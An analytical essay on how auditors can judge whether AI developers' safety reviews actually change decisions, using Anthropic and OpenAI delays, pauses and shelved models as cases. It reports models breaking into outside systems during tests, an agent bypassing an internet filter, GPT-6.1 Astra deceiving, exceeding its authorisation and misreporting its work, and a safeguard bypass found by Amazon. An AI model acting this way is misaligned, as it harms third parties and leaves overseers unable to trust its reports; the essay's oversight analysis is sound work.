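Robert Cooper, who developed the Stage-Gate method, describes a common complaint that companies have too many projects in development. Each project gets too few people and too little money, reaches the market late and then often sells poorly. One of his remedies is what he calls "Gates with Teeth". The complaint also counts against the manager's reply. If teams were dropping weak projects because they expected a refusal, fewer projects should be competing for the same staff. Having too many suggests that the gates aren't deterring teams from continuing.

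A commercial gate differs from a safety gate because the managers who run it also want the product to make money, but the comparison suggests a check for an auditor of an AI developer. If teams anticipate the safety rules, the plans they submit should already be sound. The auditor could give a sample of approved plans, as first submitted, to an independent expert who doesn't know the outcome. If the expert finds serious gaps that the reviewers let through, or if the developer keeps having to add basic protections after release, the teams were not anticipating a strict review.

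### Evidence that teams anticipate the rules

A developer with a rubber-stamp process can say "our teams anticipate the rules" just as easily as one with a binding process, so the statement alone is not evidence either way. It also allows the developer to treat every approval as a sign that the teams have done their job. Robert Dahl objected to theories of a hidden ruling elite because no evidence could disprove them, and the same objection applies here. But engineers and product managers who change a plan to meet the rules usually leave drafts, messages and budgets that the developer can show to an auditor in confidence.

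The most convincing evidence is a plan that changed after early advice. Suppose a product team proposes in March to let a new model run programs on customers' computers without asking permission. A safety reviewer comments that this would probably fail review, and ten days later the team adds a permission step. The reviewers approve the plan in May without conditions. In a log of final decisions, this looks like an ordinary approval, but the March draft and the comment show that the process probably changed the product.

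An auditor can examine such cases much as Cameron and colleagues examined veto threats, by finding the reviewer's objection, checking that the change came later and deciding whether the change addressed it. The researchers had at least two people code each bill independently, and they agreed 91% of the time on whether Congress had made concessions. The auditor would also need to check that the team had no other reason for the change, such as a demand from customers.

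The rate a developer reports depends heavily on when its log starts. A developer that records only final submissions, as the Department of Justice does, could report a rate like 3% where a fuller log would give 39%. It would do better to record each plan when the team first discusses it with a reviewer. The surveillance court keeps the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes on every application, so that the next judge can consult them if the government seeks a renewal. A developer could keep similar notes with little extra work, since its reviewers have to write down their concerns anyway.

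The log should also include withdrawn proposals, with the reason the team gave at the time. A developer could follow the practice of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and count a launch as denied if a team cancels it after an unfavourable early opinion.

Some plans never reach a reviewer, even informally, so an auditor has to ask the people who would have proposed them. Useful answers include details that the auditor can check, unlike a general claim that the company builds safety in from the start. For example, a product manager might say that in June she dropped a plan to offer a model without usage limits because she expected it to fail the cybersecurity review. The auditor can compare her account with budget requests and messages from that month. The auditor should interview people separately and include some who have left the company, since current staff may have rehearsed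 their answers.

Some managers may have no such story, because many products raise no serious safety concern and people forget ideas they abandoned quickly. But if twenty managers who work on the most capable models can't name a single plan they dropped or changed in two years, the rules probably have little influence on what they propose.

Auditors should also check that the drafts became safer, not just easier to approve. A team that expects objections may divide a large release into several small updates, each too minor to need a full review. Its drafts will have changed because it anticipated the rules, but the public will face the same danger.

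### When a bad plan reaches the gate

Teams will anticipate a refusal only if they believe the reviewers would refuse a bad plan. They will also sometimes misjudge the rules, especially with new staff or a new kind of model, so reviewers can expect to receive a plainly unacceptable plan occasionally, even when the process is well understood. The company's response to such a plan is the best test of whether the other teams had reason to be careful.

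The veto figures show that presidents used the veto far more often in serious conflicts than on routine bills, and that they carried out their threats when Congress ignored them. A safety process that binds should have a similar pattern, with few objections to routine updates and many more to plans that come close to a dangerous threshold. If reviewers object at the same rate however dangerous the plan is, they are probably not responding to the danger.

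A single bad plan that goes through unchanged can therefore weaken the developer's argument out of proportion to its share of the record. Other teams will hear about it and learn that they can take the same risk. The damage is smaller if the developer later admits the mistake and accepts some loss to correct it, because the teams then have a reason to expect a different decision next time.

Sometimes no one has submitted a bad plan, and the auditor has to rely on the drafts, withdrawals and interviews or submit a test case. A young company may have little of either kind of evidence, in which case the auditor has no grounds for calling its process either binding or a rubber stamp. But if the company has operated for several years and a thorough search finds no altered drafts, that counts against the process, because teams that regularly changed their plans should have left some record.

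### When reviewers anticipate the leadership

Reviewers can also anticipate how executives will react. If the chief executive has overridden them three times, they may stop recommending delays they expect to be rejected, or ask only for protections the product team has already offered. Later decisions will then look like agreement between safety and business, and the absence of new overrides may look like an improvement.

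Frequent informal contact makes it harder to tell whether a process binds. The surveillance court's legal staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week, and Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that critics could accuse the two sides of working too closely together. The court may have used the meetings to correct weak applications early, or the government may have used them to find out how little it needed to change. This doubt is stronger at an AI developer, where product teams and safety reviewers work for the same company and may talk every day.

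An auditor can compare the first and last versions of the plan and the safety finding to see which side gave way. Suppose the reviewers first write that a model needs six more weeks of testing, and the product team wants to launch in two. If the final plan allows six weeks, the team gave way. If the launch date stays the same and the reviewers conclude that two weeks are enough, the auditor should look for new evidence from between the drafts, such as a test result that removed the original concern. Without such evidence, the reviewers probably changed their finding to fit the launch date.

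## Judging a delay or a pause

A developer that announces a delay usually gives the new date and a reason, but seldom the earlier plan or the safety finding. Outsiders must then use other evidence to judge whether the safety process caused the delay. Six questions help, and they are best taken in order. Without a record of the earlier date, for example, it is hard to say how long the delay was or what the developer lost by it.

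| Question | Answer that supports the developer's claim | Answer that proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Was the earlier date on record beforehand? | A dated plan, ideally one that an outsider has seen | A date the company first mentions when it announces the delay |
| Did a finding of the safety process trigger the delay? | A test result or a reviewer's objection from before the decision | A general wish to be careful |
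| What had to change before work resumed? | Specific conditions that someone wrote down at the start | Safety work that was going on anyway |
| Did work resume on a criterion or on a calendar date? | Work restarted after someone checked the conditions | Work restarted on the announced day, whatever the progress |
| What else explains the delay? | Everything except the safety work was ready | Missing chips, an unfinished product or a government order |
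| What did it cost? | Sales or a lead over rivals that the company expected to lose | A pause in work that nobody was waiting for |

There can be good answers to these questions even when a delay is short. In February 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

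The developer delayed the launch because of a warning and ended the delay because of a test result, despite commercial pressure to launch on time. If Bloomberg's account is right, the case belongs in the hold/hold cell of the table of recommendations and outcomes. A sceptic could object that the account appeared months later, that it draws partly on Amodei's own recollection, and that the developer gave up little by waiting a week.

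### Anthropic's November date

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 is much longer but harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing to follow them, including the delay to pretraining from November to January.

The technology blog Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The dates are also vague. The delay could be about six weeks if it ran from late November to early January, or thirteen if it ran from 1 November to 31 January.

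There is one earlier record, the prospectus that Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. A company must publish a prospectus, which tells investors about its finances and risks, before it sells shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic disclosed in the risk section that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model because it wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy. According to Tech Trenches, which quotes the prospectus, the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month".

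Even the blog's sceptical author believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If this is the same delay, the company decided on it before November began, so it can't have missed a November start and then invented a safety reason. It could still have known in October that it would miss the date. The quoted wording gives the length of the delay but not the original date.

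Treating the two delays as the same one is an inference. In October Anthropic mentioned only theft, but in November it also mentioned alignment. If the October delay was separate, the November date had already been postponed once, and the model has been delayed twice. An auditor could check by asking for every planned start date since the summer and the day each one changed.

Tech Trenches may also be too sure that no outsider saw the date. The blog reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying the pace of the company's AI development. According to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They might well have come across the plan for the next large training run. Neither account suggests that METR checked the plan, but an auditor could ask about it.

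### What started the delay and what would end it

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. If that is true, it rules out one rival explanation. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers may stop work because it fears lawsuits or angry customers, even if it has no safety process.

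Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus, NDTV reports, that four of its models had reached real computer systems during security tests because a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. One model used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system and then viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic responded by suspending some security tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Amodei says the pretraining delay, unlike these pauses, did not follow an incident.

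His statement also weakens the case that the safety process was responsible. None of the published accounts mentions a test result, a crossed threshold or a recommendation from reviewers. Mathur reports that the company raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models. A security review may have persuaded the leadership to do this, but Anthropic has not published one. Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning his principles for legislation. Such a demonstration to lawmakers and competitors may be sincere and do some good, but leaders can make one without any adverse finding.

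Anthropic has described plenty of safety work. Mathur lists restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, fixes for more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems, and a programme to replace outside software with the company's own. Anthropic is also improving its training data. Before it adopts a major new algorithm, it checks whether people will still be able to monitor the models that use it.

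It is unclear which of these tasks is delaying the new model. Anthropic has already made the 18,000 repairs and set up the clusters, but is still replacing the software and working on the training data. A condition such as "no pretraining until the whole run can happen inside the restricted clusters" would let an auditor check whether the company was ready. Without such a condition, Anthropic could start in January with any amount of the work unfinished and still say it had used the time well.

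The staff transfers are better evidence that the delay is real, because engineers working on security have less time to prepare a training run. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models, and that it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

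The restart depends on a date that Anthropic can extend. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as writing that the company "will extend the delay if we are not satisfied with our safety and ...". This is a loose criterion, and only Anthropic can judge whether it has been met. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X in August that pacing means giving yourself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars rather than delaying for a fixed period, Axios reported. By her standard, Anthropic would need to say what the bar is before it starts training.

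January will therefore provide new evidence. If Anthropic names its conditions in advance and its embedded evaluators confirm that it has met them, the date will have depended on the safety work. If training begins on schedule without those steps, outsiders will not know whether the safety work was finished. A further delay could be stronger evidence than the first if everything else was ready.

### Other explanations for the timing

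Anthropic had several reasons to want good publicity at the end of November. Its shares started trading on 19 November, and Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters that day. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Over the weekend before the essay, rumours spread that the company had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts doubt them.

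These events may explain why Amodei publicised the delay when he did. They can't explain the decision itself if it was the one Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October. But public pressure on the industry began earlier. The timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* starts in July and includes admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic may have chosen a delay partly because critics were calling for one.

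The delay may also have had a more ordinary cause. A large training run needs chips, data and finished code, and Anthropic may have been short of one of them in November. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and thinks it will need more, so training could well compete with paying customers for chips. No published evidence shows that this caused the delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic into the right choice in ways that are not obvious. A project schedule from September, with the delivery dates for the chips, would help to show whether that happened here.

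### What the six weeks cost

Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to Amodei's claim that six weeks is a substantial loss. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But a prospectus usually lists every risk the company can think of, so the warning doesn't show how much Anthropic expected to lose.

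Two things reduce Anthropic's loss from the pause. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that the company's continuing smaller-scale research will make up some of the delay, though by no means all. The company also kept selling new products. Tech Trenches reports that it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

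Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where he works. In that model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If the company did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, according to the same forecasting model.

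Lifland's figures measure the delay's effect on dangerous capabilities, so they are little help in estimating lost sales. Customers may have to wait the full six weeks for a better product even if research hardly slows. But the figures suggest that a delay's length is a poor measure of how much a developer has given up.

The rise in Anthropic's share price also doesn't show that investors saw no cost in the delay, or that Anthropic profited from announcing it. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, at $106.45, according to WPXI. But EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that they had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day and were up more than 3% before Monday's opening. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was about to add Anthropic to some of them, and funds that track those indexes would have to buy the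 shares.

MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* also mentions an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, and lists the training delay as bad news for the shares. With so many causes, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay. If the October disclosure described the same delay, investors knew about it before the shares began trading, and the price should already have reflected most of its cost.

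### Where the Anthropic delay belongs in the table

On the public evidence, Anthropic's delay belongs in the go/hold cell, which is for restraint that leadership chose without the process requiring it. The company probably postponed something, and it may have accepted a real loss. But nobody has pointed to a recommendation to hold, and Amodei presents the decision as a voluntary move to a higher standard.

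The delay is therefore evidence more about Anthropic's present leaders than about its safety process. That would change if Anthropic's security staff had recommended, in a document dated before 26 October, that the company not begin pretraining until it had better protection against theft, and the leadership had wanted to begin in November. The case would then move to hold/hold, and it would be one of the more valuable conflict cases on record because it concerned a new flagship model.

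### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 has a clearer trigger. Axios reported that it followed the company's finding about Astra's cybersecurity risks. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment, and told another journalist that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused for two weeks any reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and had kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

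The pause is a better candidate for hold/hold than Anthropic's delay because it followed a finding about the model. It also fits OpenAI's rule that a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, a month earlier, and NDTV links the pause to that attack. OpenAI might have stopped some training after the attack even without a safety framework.

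OpenAI also had an interest in keeping its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more researchers would have left without it. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. To distinguish between these motives, an auditor would need to see the Safety Advisory Group's advice from early August, and to know when the large run was originally due to start and what test or new safeguard allowed it to begin on the 28th.

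Press accounts disagree about what caused OpenAI's next pause, in September. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked it to incidents over the summer. Both accounts put an incident before the pause, so the pause is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a worrying test result.

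According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI would judge its own progress, as Anthropic did in its delay. The release of GPT-6 Cyber in November doesn't show when or why training restarted, because OpenAI may have trained that model before the pause. An auditor would compare the September list of missing safeguards with the safeguards working when the first new run began.

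In an older example, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in years, which anyone can download and modify, for more than one reason. Altman postponed it in June 2025, saying the researchers had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In July he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and gave no new date. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, after its staff had trained a version to be harmful and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold.

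The second delay does fairly well on the questions about conditions and restarting, since the tests addressed a stated worry and OpenAI had not fixed a date in advance. Testing first also made sense, because a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded. But the schedule had already slipped once for technical reasons, and the model may have needed a few more weeks of ordinary work in July.

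### Separating one cause from another

When several causes overlap, an auditor can calculate how much of a delay was due to safety. Let S be the day the developer met its last safety condition. Let C be the day it could otherwise have gone ahead, which is either the planned date or the day everything else was ready, whichever came later. Then:

delay due to safety = S − C, or zero if S is not later than C

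Suppose Anthropic's chips were ready on 20 December and its security work finished on 10 January. Safety would then account for only three weeks of the delay, even if the company had planned to start in early November.

Outsiders rarely know either date, but they can sometimes use a comparison instead. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's release in the European Union and the United Kingdom with its release in the United States. The American date is, in effect, an estimate of when the company would have released the model in Europe without European rules. For each delay or missing release, the researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely cause.

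The researchers found 68 cases of delayed or withheld releases. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively gave regulation as the main cause in 56 cases, though not necessarily the only one, and data protection law was the most common obstacle. In nine cases the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays, but most of the period they studied came before its rules for general-purpose models applied.

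Comparing releases of the same model can narrow down the cause of a delay. Anthropic launched the Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU 71 days after the United States, but software developers in both places got access to the model at the same time. If the company had thought the model too dangerous for Europe, it would presumably have held back both versions. The difference suggests that the delay came from something specific to the consumer app, such as rules on personal data.

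The dataset can't show how often safety processes delay releases. If a safety finding led a developer to postpone a launch by a month everywhere, GovAI's method would record no delay, since the European and American dates would still match. An auditor could make a similar comparison inside a company, between models that need a full safety review and similar ones that don't. If both kinds usually miss their planned dates by a month, the review probably isn't the cause of the delay.

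Sometimes the cause of a delay or pause lies outside the company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a safer version of Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public. *The week that changed AI* (Sebastian Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's protections against use in cyberattacks. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the US Treasury secretary on 11 June. The next day the government demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. It then banned foreign nationals from using them, which Anthropic treated as effectively a ban on the models.

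Anthropic lost a new flagship product in the suspension, but any company would have had to obey the order, with or without a safety process. The suspension is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that Anthropic's own process changes its decisions. The useful evidence would come from the short time between Amazon's warning and the government's demand. If Anthropic's reviewers recommended withdrawing Fable 5 in that time, an auditor should find out how the leadership responded before the government made the decision for them.

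## Judging a blocked release or a required safeguard

A blocked release seems to be stronger evidence than a delay because the developer gives up its plan for the model. But a block can have causes other than safety, and the developer may keep using the model, or parts of it, privately. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of a blocked release.

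### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model was going to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

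In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on deception and on acting beyond its authorisation, which means doing things the user had not allowed without checking first. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

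The model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the end of a task, which was an improvement customers would like. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles. Some of the behaviour that worried the testers may therefore have come with the persistence that OpenAI wanted to sell, which would make this at least partly a conflict case.

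It is unclear who made the decision. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, says OpenAI's researchers voiced the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome to the press. The published accounts don't mention the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations under OpenAI's safety framework. If the group recommended holding the model and leadership agreed, the case belongs in the hold/hold cell. If the product team withdrew the model after seeing the scores, the tests still changed the decision, but the case is weaker evidence of whether leadership would accept an unwelcome recommendation.

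It is also unclear whether OpenAI set the pass mark beforehand. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not published the bar. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by the two failings. The timing matters a great deal in a near miss, because a small change to the pass mark afterwards could have turned a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass.

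GPT-6 Astra's scores are a partial substitute. OpenAI had released that model a few weeks earlier, so it probably had those scores before it finished testing the new one. "No more deceptive than the model we already sell" would be a sensible rule that an auditor could easily check. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had adopted it.

OpenAI's customers still had other new models to use. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. No replacement for the October launch appears in the September reports. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, but only to vetted customers and for a different purpose.

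OpenAI is also keeping the base model, which is the product of pretraining and the most expensive part of the model. Later stages of training shape it into something people can use. Engadget reports that future versions of GPT-6 will use the same base. OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of the problems and to apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. It blocked one version of the model but postponed the use of the base, which may be why Engadget calls the decision a cancellation while Japan Today calls it a delay.

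An auditor should therefore track the base model as well as the name. If a retrained version came out in December under a new name, the commercial effect would be a delay of about two months. The auditor should also ask how OpenAI tested that version. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the problem. OpenAI would need to show that the improvement holds on tests it did not use in the retraining.

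### Other reasons to shelve the model

A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision but makes it weaker evidence that a safety process changed the outcome, because a carmaker with no interest in safety would also hold the car back for fear of recalls and lawsuits. OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any safety process, because business customers won't give their files and accounts to software that hides what it does with them.

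OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure, which made it a very bad time to promote a model that exceeded its instructions. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and, Engadget reports, into Australia's Medicare system, a German coding forum and a service that distributes Ruby programs. In the week before the decision, OpenAI told The New York Times that its agents had also targeted websites of two federal agencies. Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. The day after the announcement, AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference.

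The pressure explains the timing of the announcement better than it explains the test results, and OpenAI may have needed both the pressure and the results to reach its decision. Pressure makes the decision weaker evidence of a binding process, as some made-up figures illustrate. Suppose a developer with a binding process would hold back a model with these results 90% of the time. A developer with a rubber-stamp process might do so 10% of the time in a quiet month, which would give the decision a likelihood ratio of 9. In a month like that September, the second developer might do so 40% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 2.

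OpenAI's September pause may also have delayed the launch, because it covered evaluation and tool use as well as training. A model meant for long, independent tasks could hardly complete its tests under those conditions. If the pause would have pushed the launch past October anyway, the findings about GPT-6.1 Astra had less effect than they seem to have had. The pause was itself a safety decision, but an auditor shouldn't count the same delay as evidence for both.

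Even so, the case is better evidence than Anthropic's pretraining delay because it includes a finding about a particular model, a planned launch month and an outcome that went against the plan. It fits provisionally in the hold/hold cell, and it shows that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI, at least when other pressures also favor stopping it. To find out whether bad results alone can stop a release, an auditor would look at how OpenAI treated earlier models with similar scores when those pressures were weaker. The auditor would also need the launch plan from before the tests, the dated scores and any written standard.

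### Releasing a model to some people

A developer can restrict a release instead of blocking it, either by giving the model to only a few users or by releasing it to everyone with some functions switched off. Either restriction is a required safeguard, and counts as "hold", if the safety process made it a condition of release.

Anthropic did this with its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In a post on X in October 2026, Amodei wrote that the company first had these models in February and did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that until then only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. The version released to the public in June was Claude Fable 5.

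Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The claim is plausible because rivals in the industry catch up quickly. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. But Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and he chose this example, along with eight others, in answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the explanation came months after the event.

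The four months are also an upper limit on how long safety delayed the release, because no company can sell a new model on the day it finishes training. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists ordinary work that a public release requires, such as building the user interface, making arrangements with cloud partners and dealing with legal questions. If Anthropic would have needed until April for this work, the cyber safeguards account for about two months. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve a large model to everyone.

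Anthropic is similarly delaying the general release of some newer models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the delays costly, although the company released updates to Mythos and Fable in the same month. The release delay has a clearer condition than the pretraining delay, because a company can measure how many attempts at misuse its systems catch. The press accounts don't give the required figure or name the models. Until Anthropic publishes both, it could release the models at any time and say that its systems had met the standard.

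OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's functions. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September. Axios then reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The rating came before these limits, and OpenAI's published framework requires safeguards at that level. Both facts support the claim that its process required the limits. Outsiders can also test whether the public version refuses such requests.

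A commercial explanation is still possible. Companies often reserve their most powerful features for selected customers, who may pay more for them. GPT-6 Cyber gives its vetted customers the sort of help that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses. The developer may have planned from the start to sell a separate cyber product. An auditor could check whether a pricing or product document from before the Critical rating already divided customers in this way.

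### Showing that a safeguard was required

A safeguard alone doesn't show that the safety process led to it, since the product team may have wanted it anyway. To prove that the safety process was the reason, a developer needs dated records of four steps.

A required safeguard should follow from a finding made before it entered the plan, such as a test in which the model helped a beginner through a dangerous procedure. The developer should then write a condition specific enough to fail, such as "block at least 99% of the attack attempts in this test set" rather than "improve the filters." Someone, preferably a person who didn't build the safeguard, should test the model again with it working, and the release should wait for a pass. If the company had already told customers the launch date and kept to it while the test was still running, the release did not depend on the result.

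The fourth step is the hardest to fake, but it is also the easiest to misread, because a real requirement may not delay the release. A good team starts work on a safeguard when early tests look worrying, and may finish on time. The developer can then show that the launch would have stopped without a pass, for example with an instruction to the release team not to switch the model on until the reviewers had signed. Evidence that the safeguard failed its first test and was then repaired and retested would be even better.

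Claude Opus 4 is an early example in which some of these steps were public. When Anthropic released the model in May 2025, it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It therefore applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, which included stronger security for the model's weights and filters that screened conversations for help with such weapons. Anthropic had already published the policy that linked this level to this danger, so the condition was set before the finding.

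The best evidence for why Claude Opus 4 got stricter filters is that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day with only its standard protections. Anthropic was selling both models to similar customers, so it would probably have put the filters on both if it had wanted them for commercial reasons. The finding about Opus 4 is the most likely explanation for the difference.

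Strict biological filters also lose a company some business, so a product team would be unlikely to ask for them. According to Constantin, Amodei claims that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's filters are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company.

The Opus 4 case is weaker on the fourth step. Anthropic announced the protections on launch day, and outsiders can't tell whether the launch had to wait for them or would have gone ahead with weaker ones. The company also narrowed one of the security requirements shortly before release, which makes it harder to say the model met the standard as first written.

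### Test results from before and after

Outsiders could check more of these steps if developers published two sets of test results. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue for testing models before and after developers add protections. The first tests measure what the model could do if someone got around the protections or stole the weights, and the second measure whether the protections work, including against people who try to defeat them.

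Test results can mislead if they cover a model only with its protections or only without them. If a protected model refuses every dangerous request, readers can't tell whether it would be dangerous without its protections. A high score on dangerous knowledge from an unprotected model doesn't show how much of that knowledge a customer could obtain. In 2025 most companies published only one of the two kinds of result. According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI published both for its o1 model, Anthropic reported on versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5.

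To show why both matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models then on sale. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they first asked chemistry questions that were related to weapons but harmless enough to get past the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
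|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge of chemistry, but GPT-4o was far more likely to help. Testing only knowledge would have missed this difference. If the test had measured only refusals, it would have rated o1 and Gemini the same, although o1 would be more dangerous if its protections failed. The results don't cover today's models, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration rather than a formal safety evaluation.

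Test results from before a required safeguard was added can show the problem it was meant to fix, and results from afterward can show whether it worked. The dates of the tests matter as much as the scores. If Anthropic published what its newer models could do in March with the old misuse filters and in January with the new ones, readers could see whether holding the release had achieved anything. They still wouldn't know who had insisted on the hold, because a product team can order the same two tests.

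A developer might object that detailed results tell attackers which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking (tricking into ignoring their protections). Bowen and colleagues suggest a less detailed disclosure, in which the company says whether the model passed a danger threshold the company had set beforehand. They also want government institutes to test the unprotected models under strict security. An institute could then confirm that the danger was real without publishing the details.

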